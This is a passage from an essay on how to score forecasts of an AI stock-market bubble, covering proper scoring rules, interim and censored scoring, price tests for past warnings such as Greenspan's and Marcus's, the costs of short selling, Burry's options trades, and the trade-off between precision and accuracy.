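The length of the periods also affects the scores. If the judge had combined 2025 and 2026 into one period, A would have given it 94% and had the best log score of the three, −0.06.

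Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should earn credit for being close. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes the argument that a forecaster who expected a draw deserves some credit when the home team wins. In simulations based on football matches, the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the Brier or ranked probability scores. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the log score, because strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. But closeness matters more to investors timing a bubble than it does in football, because being a year early costs a short seller much less than being five years early. It therefore makes sense to report the ranked probability score next to the split log score.

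A simpler way to reward near misses is to count neighboring periods as hits. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did this in its flu forecasting contests. Forecasts of the peak week got credit for the probability they gave to the actual peak week and to the weeks just before and after it. Under this rule, A has the best score for the bubble, at ln 0.96, or −0.04.

But Bracher (2019) showed in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* that the CDC's rule was improper. A forecaster who thinks the peak is equally likely in weeks 3, 4 and 5 can expect a score of −0.27 for reporting those probabilities. Claiming to be certain of week 4 scores zero, the best possible, whichever of the three weeks is the peak. Bracher also took real forecasts of the 2016/17 flu season from Los Alamos National Laboratory and made them overconfident in this way. Their average score for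 the week in which the season began improved from −0.39 to −0.33. Bracher doubted that anyone had cheated deliberately, but teams that tuned their models to the contest's score could have made their forecasts overconfident by accident. The ranked probability score also gives credit for near misses, but it is strictly proper.

### The diagnosis stays unscored

The "whether" score concerns the burst. It doesn't grade the claim that prices are too high, which nobody can observe directly. A forecaster's probability of a burst combines two possibilities:

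$$P(\text{burst})=P(\text{bubble})\,P(\text{burst}\mid\text{bubble})+P(\text{no bubble})\,P(\text{burst}\mid\text{no bubble})$$

where a fall from any cause counts as a burst. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI shares are in a bubble and thinks it has a 60% chance of bursting in time. Another thinks a bubble is only 50% likely, but that it would certainly burst in time, and that fairly priced shares would have a 20% chance of the same fall. Both arrive at 60%. If they also agree on the years, they will get identical scores whatever happens, although one is twice as confident in the diagnosis.

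C's 85% is ambiguous too. C might think that AI shares are fairly priced, or that they are far too expensive and will stay that way until 2030. A judge who wants to know has to ask C for a separate probability that there is a bubble and test it against later earnings.

The scores also don't test a forecaster's reasons. Luu notes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that even a perfect record can rest on wrong reasons.

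### A date with no probability

Ed Zitron gave no probability with his estimate of around February 2027. It could be the most likely month, the average date, or the date by which the chance of a burst reaches 50%, and these can be years apart. In the earlier example with a 3% monthly risk, the next month is the most likely, but the average wait is nearly three years. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance either how the judge will score them or which of these figures to give.

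The best date to ask for is the median, which the burst is equally likely to come before or after. A judge can score it by counting the months between the forecast and the burst, and the forecaster does best by naming their true median. No scoring rule gives forecasters the same incentive to name the date they think most likely. An average date is hard to judge before the burst because it depends on the distant future. Moving some probability from 2035 to 2050 changes the average, but nobody can check in 2027 whether that change is right. If the bubble might never burst, the average isn't finite.

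A judge can also treat a bare date as a claim of certainty. Someone who said only "2025" then has a ranked probability score of 1, for being one year off, which is worse than B's 0.56 but better than C's 1.54. Their log score is minus infinity, because the forecast gave 2026 no chance. The flu contests prevented infinite scores by setting a minimum of −10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this limit makes the log score improper. A forecaster who gives an outcome less than about one chance in 22,000 can lower that to zero without risking a worse score.

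"No later than" dates need a different scoring rule. Suppose a judge takes "No later than Q2 2026" to mean that Zitron was 90% sure the bubble would burst by the end of that quarter. The rule for a 90% date adds a penalty of 0.9 points for each month the burst comes after the date and 0.1 for each month it comes before. On 6 December 2026 the bubble had still not burst by Zitron's own definition, so his penalty had already reached about 4.7 points.

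A judge can score a window by adding a penalty for its width to a penalty for missing the burst. If forecasters give windows with a 60% chance of containing the burst, a 20% chance that it comes earlier and a 20% chance that it comes later, the score is 0.2 times the width plus the distance by which the window missed. Measured in months, a three-month window that misses by one month scores 1.6, which is better than the 2.4 for a year-long window that contains the burst.

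### Words that the judge turns into numbers

Some forecasters attach a number to a vague word. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts with verdicts, one person called it "likely (p=.6)" that an OpenAI model would solve a famous open mathematics problem that year. None did, so the forecast's log score is ln 0.4, or −0.92. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human had no number, so a judge would have to supply one to score it.

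The probability a judge assigns to a verbal forecast greatly affects its log score. Gary Marcus thought a collapse "likely" by the end of 2024. If that meant 60%, his log score is also −0.92, but if it meant 90%, it is −2.30. Luu's reading of Zitron's strongest statements as 99.9999% would give −13.8 for each miss, 15 times the penalty at 60%. The Brier score is less sensitive to the judge's reading, since its penalty rises only from 0.72 at 60% to 2.00 at 99.9999%.

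The judge may also have to fill in probabilities for outcomes that a forecaster never mentioned. Suppose A had said only that there was a 90% chance of a burst in 2025. The remaining 10% could be divided in many ways:

| Judge's reading of A (2025/2026/2027/none) | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 90/8/1/1 | −2.53 | 0.81 |
| 90/4/2/4 | −3.22 | 0.82 |
| 90/1/1/8 | −4.61 | 0.82 |

A's log score beats C's −3.00 on the first reading but loses on the other two, so the judge's choice of reading would decide the contest. The ranked probability score hardly changes across the readings. A judge should therefore settle the conversions before the outcome is known, use the same ones for everybody, and publish the scores for a range of readings. If the ranking changes within that range, the contest is undecided.

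### A window that is still open

Many bubble forecasts have deadlines years away. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology face a similar problem with floods. They had 665 sets of seven-day river forecasts, and in more than 81% of cases the water didn't reach even the minor flood level within the week.

Their solution is to score only what the forecast implied up to a cutoff date *τ*. With higher scores better, their version of the log score becomes

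$$S_\tau=\begin{cases}\ln P(T=t)&\text{if the burst came in period } t\le\tau\\ \ln P(T>\tau)&\text{if there was no burst by }\tau\end{cases}$$

At the end of 2025, with no burst yet, A's score is ln 0.10, because A had given that outcome a 10% chance. A burst in 2026 then adds the logarithm of the forecaster's hazard rate for that year.

| Forecaster | Score at the end of 2025 | Added by a burst in 2026 | Total |
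|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.30 | −0.92 | −3.22 |
| B | −0.22 | −1.39 | −1.61 |
| C | −0.05 | −2.94 | −3.00 |

(C's parts add up to −2.99 because of rounding.)

A put 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points on 2026, a hazard rate of 40%. A therefore had the best forecast of the three for 2026 and fell behind only because of the forecast for 2025. This assumes A would have kept the same proportions after the first year. If A published a new date instead, the new forecast needs its own score.

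Until the bubble bursts, the forecaster who gave the lowest chance of a burst by the cutoff always leads. Interim scores therefore favour sceptics, and a judge should publish them with their date. By 6 December 2026, about 2.3 years had passed for the forum commenter who saw an 80% chance of a bust within five years. If the risk was the same every month, the commenter's interim score was −0.74. The benchmark for an ordinary industry, a 31% chance over five years, scored −0.17, and the 85% benchmark for an industry that had doubled scored −0.87, but one bad quarter for AI could reverse that order.

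Leaving out the open cases is a mistake because it can reward the worse forecaster. When Taggart and colleagues checked their simulated products after four months, about 21% had broken down. Scored on those alone, the forecaster who always expected breakdowns too soon beat the one whose probabilities were correct. The correct forecaster came out ahead once they included the products that were still working and used a suitable rule. But even a sound rule can rank flawed forecasters differently at different cutoffs, as it did for two of the imaginary forecasters at six and twelve months, so the judge should choose the cutoff in advance too.

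Sometimes observation ends unexpectedly, for example because an exchange stops publishing an index. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) handles this by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the observation before scoring it. The score is fair only if the reason for the interruption is unrelated to when the bubble bursts. That condition fails when a company leaves the stock exchange because it is collapsing.

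### How much one burst can prove

A difference between two log scores corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. B gave a burst in 2026 a 20% chance and A gave it 4%, so the burst is five times as likely under B's probabilities as under A's. It is only 1.25 times as likely under C's as under A's. Someone who had trusted A and C equally should now put about 56% on C and 44% on A, so the combined score barely separates them. The two parts of the score are more informative, because the burst itself favors A over C by 6.4 to 1, while its date favors C over A by 8 to 1.

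Winning also means little if the other forecasters are poor. A reader of *Bubbles for Fama* could have forecast 31/22/15/32 without knowing anything about AI, by using the rate at which American industries crashed after doubling. That scores −1.51, slightly better than B. The rate for an ordinary industry gives 7/7/6/80 and a score of −2.66, which still beats A and C. A judge can use a forecast like these as a benchmark and subtract its score from the forecaster's. Meteorologists often then divide the result by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally makes a proper rule improper.

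Separating luck from skill takes many forecasts. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament in which a perfect forecaster finishes with a penalty of 25, while a slightly worse one averages 26 but still wins about 15% of the time. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to reliably detect a small advantage over betting markets. Larger differences in skill take fewer forecasts to detect, but Greenwood and colleagues, looking at 85 years of data, found only 40 American industries that had doubled. Nobody will predict enough bubbles to prove a small advantage, and a hundred forecasts about the same AI boom still mostly test forecasters on one event.

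A forecasting record that includes only crashes is worse than a short record. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if judges look only at extreme events, forecasters have a reason to overstate the risk of them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten industries a 90% chance of crashing, another gives each a 10% chance, and one industry crashes. The first forecaster scores −0.11 on that industry and the second scores −2.30. Over all ten industries, the first totals −20.83 and the second −3.25. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) lists financial crises among the events that create this incentive.

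Even a complete record of probabilities leaves out how far prices moved. Econlib's *99 lead balloons* imagines that the economist Tyler Cowen identifies 99 bubbles and that all 99 assets quickly become worthless. The post argues that Cowen's record would still have to include an earlier call that Bitcoin was a bubble at $30. Shorting $100 of each of the 99 assets would have made at most $9,900, while shorting $100 of Bitcoin at $30 would have lost $99,900 by the time it reached $30,000.

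## Judging the defence that a forecast was only early

When a predicted crash does not come, forecasters often say it is still on its way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard similar defences from many kinds of experts. Over about 20 years, he asked 284 people who made their living commenting on politics and economics a range of questions, including whether the dot-com bubble would burst, and had them give probabilities for several possible outcomes of each. He collected 82,361 predictions and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

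The experts were overconfident. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple algorithms did better than the experts. When their forecasts failed, many experts said they had only got the timing wrong. A chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists two other common defences: that the event had almost happened, and that the forecaster had been unlucky.

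Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule said they should. The same rule shows how much a missed date should count against the diagnosis of a bubble:

$$\frac{P(\text{bubble}\mid\text{no burst})}{P(\text{no bubble}\mid\text{no burst})}=\frac{P(\text{bubble})}{P(\text{no bubble})}\times\frac{P(\text{no burst}\mid\text{bubble})}{P(\text{no burst}\mid\text{no bubble})}$$

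Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AI shares are in a bubble. She thinks a bubble would have a 90% chance of bursting within a year, and that fairly priced shares would have a 10% chance of falling as far. If the year passes without a burst, the odds of a bubble drop from 4 to 0.44 (4 × 0.1/0.9), and her confidence should drop to 31%. If she had given a bubble a 30% chance of bursting that year, her confidence would drop only to 76%.

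The defence is fair if, before the deadline passed, the forecaster had allowed for a late burst. A forecaster who had not can still maintain that there is a bubble if she admits that bubbles last longer than she thought, but her next forecast should then allow much more time for it to burst.

### A margin stated in advance

"2027, give or take a year" is a different forecast from "2027" because it covers 36 months instead of 12. At a hazard rate of 3% a month, the chance of a burst is about 31% within 12 months and 67% within 36. A forecaster who states the margin in advance therefore earns less credit for being right. Adding the margin after a miss is an attempt to claim the credit for a 12-month forecast while being judged on a 36-month one.

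If a forecaster gave no margin, a judge should record a miss and report how late the event was relative to the time the forecaster allowed. A year's delay matters little for a ten-year forecast but a lot for a forecast of "days or weeks". Nvidia's shares did not peak until 113 weeks after Gary Marcus's August 2024 post. Even if his "weeks" meant eight weeks, that is about 14 times as long as he allowed.

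Optimists about AI need the same defence, and a judge who calls an overdue self-driving car "late" but an overdue crash "wrong" is applying two standards. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis, covers 239 public predictions and promises about AI that named a target year, going back to 1958. Of these, 13 came true on time, five came true late and 17 came true in part, while another 89 had not come true. For those 89, the median time elapsed was already 3.7 times what the speaker had allowed.

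### Deadlines that move

Some forecasters replace each missed date with a new one. Suppose one gives a 90% chance of a burst "this year", repeats it every January, and is finally right in the fourth year. Another says 25% every year. Their total log scores depend on how many years pass before the burst:

| Missed years before the burst | 90% every year | 25% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | −1.39 |
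| 1 | −2.41 | −1.67 |
| 2 | −4.71 | −1.96 |
| 3 | −7.01 | −2.25 |

If the burst comes in the fourth year, after three misses, the forecaster who gives 90% every year has a total log score of 3 ln 0.1 + ln 0.9, or −7.01. The forecaster who gives 25% every year has a better total of 3 ln 0.75 + ln 0.25, or −2.25. This sequence is about 117 times as likely under the 25% forecasts as under the 90% forecasts. The 90% forecaster scores higher only if the burst comes in the first year.

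Anyone who keeps predicting a crash will probably be right in the end. If the true chance of a crash is 25% a year, a forecaster who says "this year" every January has a 68% chance of being right within four years and a 94% chance within ten. A judge who looks only at the last forecast would see a confident and correct prediction.

The same thing happens when many people issue warnings. 虎嗅网 counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organizations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. At more than two a month, at least one was likely to come shortly before the peak, whenever it was. Whoever issued it would deserve little credit for the timing without a record of timing other forecasts well.

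Forecasters should still change their dates when they learn something new, such as the tightening of credit in autumn 2026, as long as the score for the old date still counts.

### Prices since the warning

If a forecaster was right that shares were overpriced and was only early, prices should eventually fall below their level on the day of the warning. The dot-com warnings of 1995 failed this test, since the Nasdaq was still about twice its 1995 level at the bottom of the crash.

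Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, gave the best-known early warning of the dot-com era on 5 December 1996. He asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values" (Federal Reserve Board, 1996). He gave no date or size for a fall, so nobody can score the question as a forecast. But the Los Angeles Times (1996) treated his words as a deliberate signal, and people have cited them as a warning ever since.

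The S&P 500 lost 0.64% the day after Greenspan's speech. The Wilshire 5000, a very broad index of American shares, then returned another 114%, including dividends, by March 2000, according to Elfenbein's *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* (2014). The table compares closing prices on the day of the speech with those at the lows of 9 October 2002. It also shows Nvidia's price on the last trading day before each of two posts by Marcus, and at its lowest close of the 2026 sell-off, on 20 November.

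| Warning | Price then | Later peak | Later low | Low compared with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan, S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 | 4% above |
| Greenspan, Nasdaq Composite | 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 | 14% below |
| Marcus, August 2024, Nvidia | $107.27 | $239.24 | $125.60 | 17% above |
| Marcus, November 2024, Nvidia | $147.63 | $239.24 | $125.60 | 15% below |

Greenspan's warning passes when judged against technology shares but fails when judged against the market as a whole. He spoke of asset values in general, so the S&P 500 is a better match for his words than technology shares are.

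The test also needs a time limit. The S&P 500 closed below its 1996 level in February 2009, but that was 12 years after Greenspan's speech and during a banking crisis. The Dow Jones Industrial Average stood at 6,437 when he spoke, according to Currency Thoughts' *Irrational Exuberance Revisited* (2008), and did not close below that even in March 2009.

Dividends and interest can change the result too. Between the speech and the 2002 low, the S&P 500 returned about 14% with dividends, while Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, returned more than 25%. Someone who sold on the day of the speech, held Treasury bills and bought back at the low would have come out ahead. But hardly anyone buys at the low, so this comparison makes the warning look more useful than it was.

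Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, avoided this problem by looking at returns over ten years. In *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered*, he argued that an overvalued market would have performed poorly over the following decade, and that this one had not. Even the Nasdaq was about 2,450 ten years after the speech, almost twice its 1996 level. His conclusion that there was no good evidence of a bubble in December 1996 is persuasive for the broad market. It doesn't justify the prices of 2000, and Siegel agreed that irrational exuberance came later.

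Whether Marcus's warning about Nvidia passes the price test depends on which of his posts a judge chooses. *CONFIRMED*, published in November 2024, described a financial collapse as likely, and Mind Matters quotes its warning that even Nvidia "might take a hit". That warning passes the test, but it was also the hardest to get wrong, because it gave no date and said only that a hit "might" happen.

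The result also changed from day to day. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026) reported that Nvidia closed at $154.57 on 1 December 2026, 5% above its price before the November post. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) reported that the shares were down 9.14% at $136.81 during trading on 4 December, which implies a close of about $150.57 the day before. They ended the day down 7.81% at about $139, 6% below the price before the November post but 29% above the price before the August one.

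Nvidia also closed at about $94, below both starting prices, during the tariff sell-off of April 2025. A judge who accepts any later low would have to count both warnings as successful by then. It is better to count only a low that comes during the collapse the forecaster predicted.

Even with this rule, a sound warning can fail the test if the burst takes long enough. Suppose a share costs $125 when its earnings justify $100, and this fair value grows by 5.5% a year. After a little over four years the fair value passes $125, so a later fall to fair value would leave the price above its level on the day of the warning. If the share cost $200 and its fair value grew from $100 by 3% a year, this would take more than 23 years. The test is fairer to people who claim that prices are double what they should be than to those who think they are modestly too high.

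### What being early costs an investor

A commentator who is three years early loses some credibility, but a short seller can lose everything. Suppose a trader shorts a share at $100, and it rises to $200 before falling to $80. The trader makes $20, but only if they can afford to keep the position open when the price reaches $200.

American brokers commonly require short sellers to start with $50 of their own money for every $100 of shares they sell. After that, the account must hold enough to buy back the share plus at least 30% of its current price. Let *m* be that percentage, and *P* the price at the start (0) and at the peak (max). The seller's own money must reach

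$$K=(1+m)P_{\max}-P_0$$

which is 1.3 × 200 − 100, or $160. The broker will first ask for more when the price passes about $115. A seller with nothing to add has to close the position there, for a loss of about $15.

A seller who finds the $160 earns $20 on it, which is 12.5%, or about 3% a year if the episode takes four years. A fee of 2% a year for borrowing the share, at an average price of $140, would come to about $11 over that time, more than half of the gain.

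Someone who already owns the share can act on the same forecast much more safely. Selling at $100 and buying back at $80 brings in the same $20, and the owner never has to meet a demand for cash. But owners who manage other people's money can still lose all their clients.

That happened to Julian Robertson, who avoided technology shares. His firm, Tiger Management, managed more than $20 billion in 1998 but only about $6 billion when he announced its closure on 30 March 2000, 20 days after the Nasdaq's peak. In his closing letter, he called the technology boom a pyramid that would eventually collapse, but he did not say when. He had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen and the airline US Airways, so his caution about technology was only one reason for the losses.

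Tony Dye, the chief investment officer of the London firm Phillips & Drew, thought British shares were far too expensive. By 1996 he was keeping billions of pounds of pension money in cash. The FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, rose from around 4,000 at the end of that year to 6,930 at the end of 1999. Clients left the firm, and Dye left early in 2000, about two months after the index peaked.

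In March 2003 the FTSE 100 closed at 3,287, lower than at any time in 1996, so Dye's warning passes the price test. For most of those years, his clients' cash had also earned more interest than shares paid in dividends. Pension funds save for decades, so clients who stayed out of shares throughout would have been better off at the 2003 low. Those who lost patience and bought shares in 1999 missed the gains and then suffered the crash.

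Michael Burry kept his position until it paid off. In May 2005 he began buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by risky American mortgages. As with insurance, his fund, Scion Capital, paid regular premiums and would collect if the bonds failed. The fund lost about 18% in 2006, and when investors asked for their money back, Burry refused to release part of it. The swaps paid off in 2007, and by the time he closed the fund in 2008, he had made more than $700 million for his investors.

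It helped that his losses were limited to the premiums, as they would not have been in a short sale, and that his investors could not force him to sell. He expected trouble in 2007 because many of the mortgages had low introductory rates that would run out after two years. By his own schedule he was hardly early, although he seemed early to clients who expected profits in 2006.

### Burry's bets against AI

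Burry's more recent bets are harder to judge because he has changed them often. In November 2025 a regulatory filing showed that he held put options on Nvidia and on Palantir, a software company. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. News reports valued the Palantir options at $912 million, which was the value of the 5 million shares they covered. Burry said he had paid only $9.2 million for the options, which let him sell the shares, then trading at around $200, for $50 each until 2027.

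In July 2026 Michael Burry added to his bets against Nvidia, the memory chip maker Micron and a fund of chip shares, according to *Big Short trader Michael Burry's rising bearish AI positions* (2026). He argued that much of the demand for chips was circular because AI companies' suppliers and lenders were financing it. In August, before Nvidia's results, he hedged by buying call options on the company, which gain value when its shares rise, as Prior (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ: NVDA) Calls As A Hedge*.

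Nix's *Michael Burry verkauft Nvidia- und Palantir-Puts* (2026) reported on 10 September, less than four weeks before Nvidia's peak, that Burry had sold puts on Nvidia and Palantir. He still had Nvidia puts in November, so he had either kept some or bought new ones. On 20 November he sold three quarters of them in two steps, the second after news that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia rebounded 31% on the next trading day, its biggest daily gain since 2003, according to 财联社's *“大空头”伯里完美闪避英伟达暴涨，上周五削减四分之三看跌仓位* (2026).

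By 26 November Burry had sold the last of his puts on the Nasdaq 100 and said he was betting almost entirely on rising prices "for now". About a quarter of his portfolio was in cash, much of it profit from puts, according to 金融界's *“大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026). He still thought Nvidia was too expensive in the long run and planned to bet against it again near $200.

Nvidia traded at about $187 at the end of September 2025, the date of the positions in Burry's first filing. It later rose 28% to its record, then closed as low as $125.60, a third below the starting price. His warning about Nvidia therefore passes the price test as of 4 December 2026. But puts expire, and a trader who replaces old ones pays for each new deadline. Judging Burry's timing would require the cost and sale price of every option, including any that lost money.

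Burry's trading profits also need to be judged separately from his forecast. He made money partly by reversing his bets within days, though his opinion of Nvidia hardly changed. A reader who had copied the position in his first filing would have had a different result.

### Who can use a warning without a date

People who warn early can reply that most of their readers are not short sellers. Banks may need a year to raise extra capital, so a warning the day before a crash would be useless to a bank regulator. A lender making a ten-year loan to a data center needs to know whether the borrower might fail at any point before the loan is repaid. A saver with 20 years until retirement may only want to know whether shares are a good investment at today's price.

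Whether they should act depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, *M* the cost of ignoring a true one, and *p* the chance that the warning is true. Acting is better on average when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The saver can decide whether to sell the $200 share without using a forecast date. Over ten years, the share loses about half a percent a year if the pessimist is right and gains 8% a year if the optimist is right. Suppose cash earns 4% a year. If the warning is false, a saver who sells earns 4 points a year less than one who keeps the share. If it is true, a saver who keeps the share earns 4.5 points a year less than one who sells. The saver should therefore sell if the chance that the pessimist is right is above 4/8.5, or 47%.

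The figures for the lender and the regulator below are made up, but the proportions are plausible. A lender that asks for more collateral may lose a customer's interest payments, while a failed loan can cost many times as much. The short seller's figures are for someone who shorts at $100 and either earns $20 or has to close the position at $200.

| Who acts | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of ignoring a true warning | Act if the chance is above |
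|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Saver | 4 | 4.5 | 47% |
| Lender | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| Regulator | 1 | 30 | 3% |

The chances in the last column concern different events. The short seller needs the price to fall before their money runs out, while the saver only needs the diagnosis to be right. Since a warning can be valuable to some readers and worthless to others, a forecaster who claims to have helped people should specify which ones.

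A warning can be too unreliable to act on even when the threshold for acting is low. In the study of The Economist's archive, crashes followed warnings only 5.7% of the time, although the coverage implied 20%. At 5.7% there are more than 16 false alarms for every crash, so acting is worthwhile only for someone who would lose more than 16 times as much from a missed crash as from a false alarm. The regulator in the table should therefore act, but the lender should not. If the lender had believed the 20% figure, it would have turned away good business needlessly.

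The cost of a false alarm also grows the longer the crash takes to arrive. If the regulator's extra capital requirement costs 1 a year and the crash comes after ten years, the total cost is 10, and the threshold rises from 3% to 25%. So the date matters to regulators too, even if they can tolerate an error of a year or two.

Officials who warn too often may be ignored the next time. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now* reports that Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, had told Greenspan that public comments on share prices were "likely to backfire and hurt your credibility". According to the article, this did happen, but it is healthy for people to learn that the Federal Reserve knows no more about share prices than anyone else.

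Greenspan also said in the speech that central bankers need not worry about a bubble whose collapse doesn't threaten production, jobs or price stability. He gave the crash of 1987 as an example of a collapse that did little harm. By that standard, a regulator in 2026 had more reason to ask how much banks and other lenders would lose if Nvidia's shares fell than when the shares would fall.

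## What a forecaster gains and loses by being specific

A bank regulator can act on an undated warning, but nobody can score it. A forecaster who adds a date, a size and a mechanism makes the warning easier to check and more useful to most readers, but also more likely to be wrong. The effect on the forecaster's reputation is harder to predict, because people tend to remember bold forecasts that came true and forget the ones that didn't.

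### The arithmetic of added detail

Suppose the analyst turns the forecast about AI shares into a story with seven steps. OpenAI misses its revenue target, lenders refuse to refinance a large data center, AI developers order less computing power, the big technology companies cut their spending, Nvidia's sales fall, chip shares halve, and they do so before the end of 2027. If each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of the whole story is

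$$0.8^7\approx 0.21$$

Every step is likely, but the story will fail almost four times out of five.

In reality the steps affect one another, so the general rule multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_7)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_7\mid A_1,\dots,A_6)$$

If the analyst's 80% for Nvidia's sales already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and likewise for the others, the answer is 21% however closely the steps are linked. But if 80% is the chance of each step taken alone, the whole story could be much more likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that credit will be tight, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and that with easy credit each has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all seven is

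$$0.75\times0.95^7+0.25\times0.35^7\approx 0.52$$

One step can also make another less likely. A slump in chip orders might lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, which would make lenders more willing to lend. In the extreme case, the seven steps could never all happen together, even though each is likely on its own.

The chance of a crash is higher than the 21% chance that the whole story comes true, because chip shares could halve for other reasons. If they have a 15% chance of halving by the deadline when the story fails, the total is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.15, or about 33%. A critic who only multiplies the steps of the story will underestimate the risk.

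Readers often mistakenly find a detailed story more likely than a plain one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example in 1983. They had asked one group at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group to estimate the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension, but the average estimate was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations that they had not thought of themselves. In the same way, readers may find "lenders will lose patience and AI shares will halve" more likely than "AI shares will halve".

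### How much error people accept for precision

Preferring a detailed forecast is sometimes reasonable. If someone asks when a bubble will burst, "this century" is probably correct but too vague to help them. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and tested it by having people rank estimates.

In their later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them the answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the answer. To explain this, Yaniv and Foster suggest that people compare the size of an error with the precision the forecaster claimed. Measured from its midpoint, an estimate of 120–140 misses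 159 by about 1.5 times its width. An estimate of 130–132 misses by 14 times its width, so it looks far worse even though its midpoint is slightly closer.

People also give ranges that are too narrow. In one of the 1997 experiments, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. If forecasters were equally overconfident about crashes, one who named the year 2027 would need a window of 17 years. Trivia questions are a poor stand-in for financial forecasts, but Yaniv and Foster also cite a study in which business managers gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own fields, and those ranges contained the answer between 38% and 58% of the time.

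People who gave wider ranges made larger errors, so the width of a range is still informative. A reader can take "2027" as a sign that the forecaster expects to be off by a year or two at most, without believing that the bubble will almost certainly burst that year.

Yaniv and Foster also point out that audiences can reward precision immediately but have to wait to reward accuracy. With a bubble forecast the wait may last years, and by then many readers will have forgotten who predicted what.

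### What a claim rules out

Specific claims rule out more outcomes, and the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is." No weather could refute the statement that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow, so nobody learns anything from it. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it.

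A claim that forbids more is also less likely to be true before anyone has tested it. One way to measure this is in bits, by taking the logarithm of its benchmark probability *p*:

$$\text{information}=-\log_2 p$$

For an industry that has doubled, the benchmark probability of a crash within five years was 85%, so a correct forecast of one provides only 0.2 bits of information. The probability of a crash within eight weeks was under 6%, so a correct forecast would provide more than 4 bits. But anyone can make a bold claim, and Popper valued such claims because they can survive a severe test. Gary Marcus's forecast of "days or weeks" did not survive.

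Popper's rule also needs adjusting for probabilistic forecasts. A forecast of a 20% chance of a burst is consistent with both a burst and no burst, so no single outcome can refute it. Scoring rules replace refutation with a penalty, which is larger when the forecast gave the actual outcome a lower probability.

When a forecast does fail, logic alone shows only that at least one of its assumptions was false. A detailed forecast helps a judge find out which. Suppose the analyst predicted that lenders would lose patience, chip orders would fall, and chip shares would halve before the end of 2027, and the shares did not halve in time:

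| What happened instead | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Lenders kept refinancing data centers | Lenders were about to run out of patience |
| Lenders refused, but chip orders held up | Chip buyers depended on borrowed money |
| Orders fell, but the shares dropped by only 20% | Investors had not already allowed for lower orders |
| All three steps happened, but the shares halved in March 2028 | The sequence would take less than 13 months |

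If lenders kept lending, the analyst's next forecast needs a later date or a different trigger. If lending stopped but orders held up, the analyst's reason for calling AI a bubble was partly wrong. A forecaster who had said only that the bubble would burst would have learned almost nothing from the same events.

Ed Zitron's estimate of February 2027 is useful because he explained how he reached it, so readers could see which assumption failed when Anthropic went public. The drawback of detail is that a forecaster who lists ten steps can usually find a few that came true and claim to have been mostly right.

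### Why forecasters stand out

An average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than almost any single forecaster, yet many professionals keep publishing forecasts far from the average. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, explained this with a model in which employers pay forecasters for accuracy and also for publicity. A forecaster gets publicity by being right, but has to share it with everyone who made the same forecast. The expected wage for forecasting a value *x* is

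$$E[w]=w^*-s(\mu-x)^2+bP\,\frac{f(x)}{n(x)}$$

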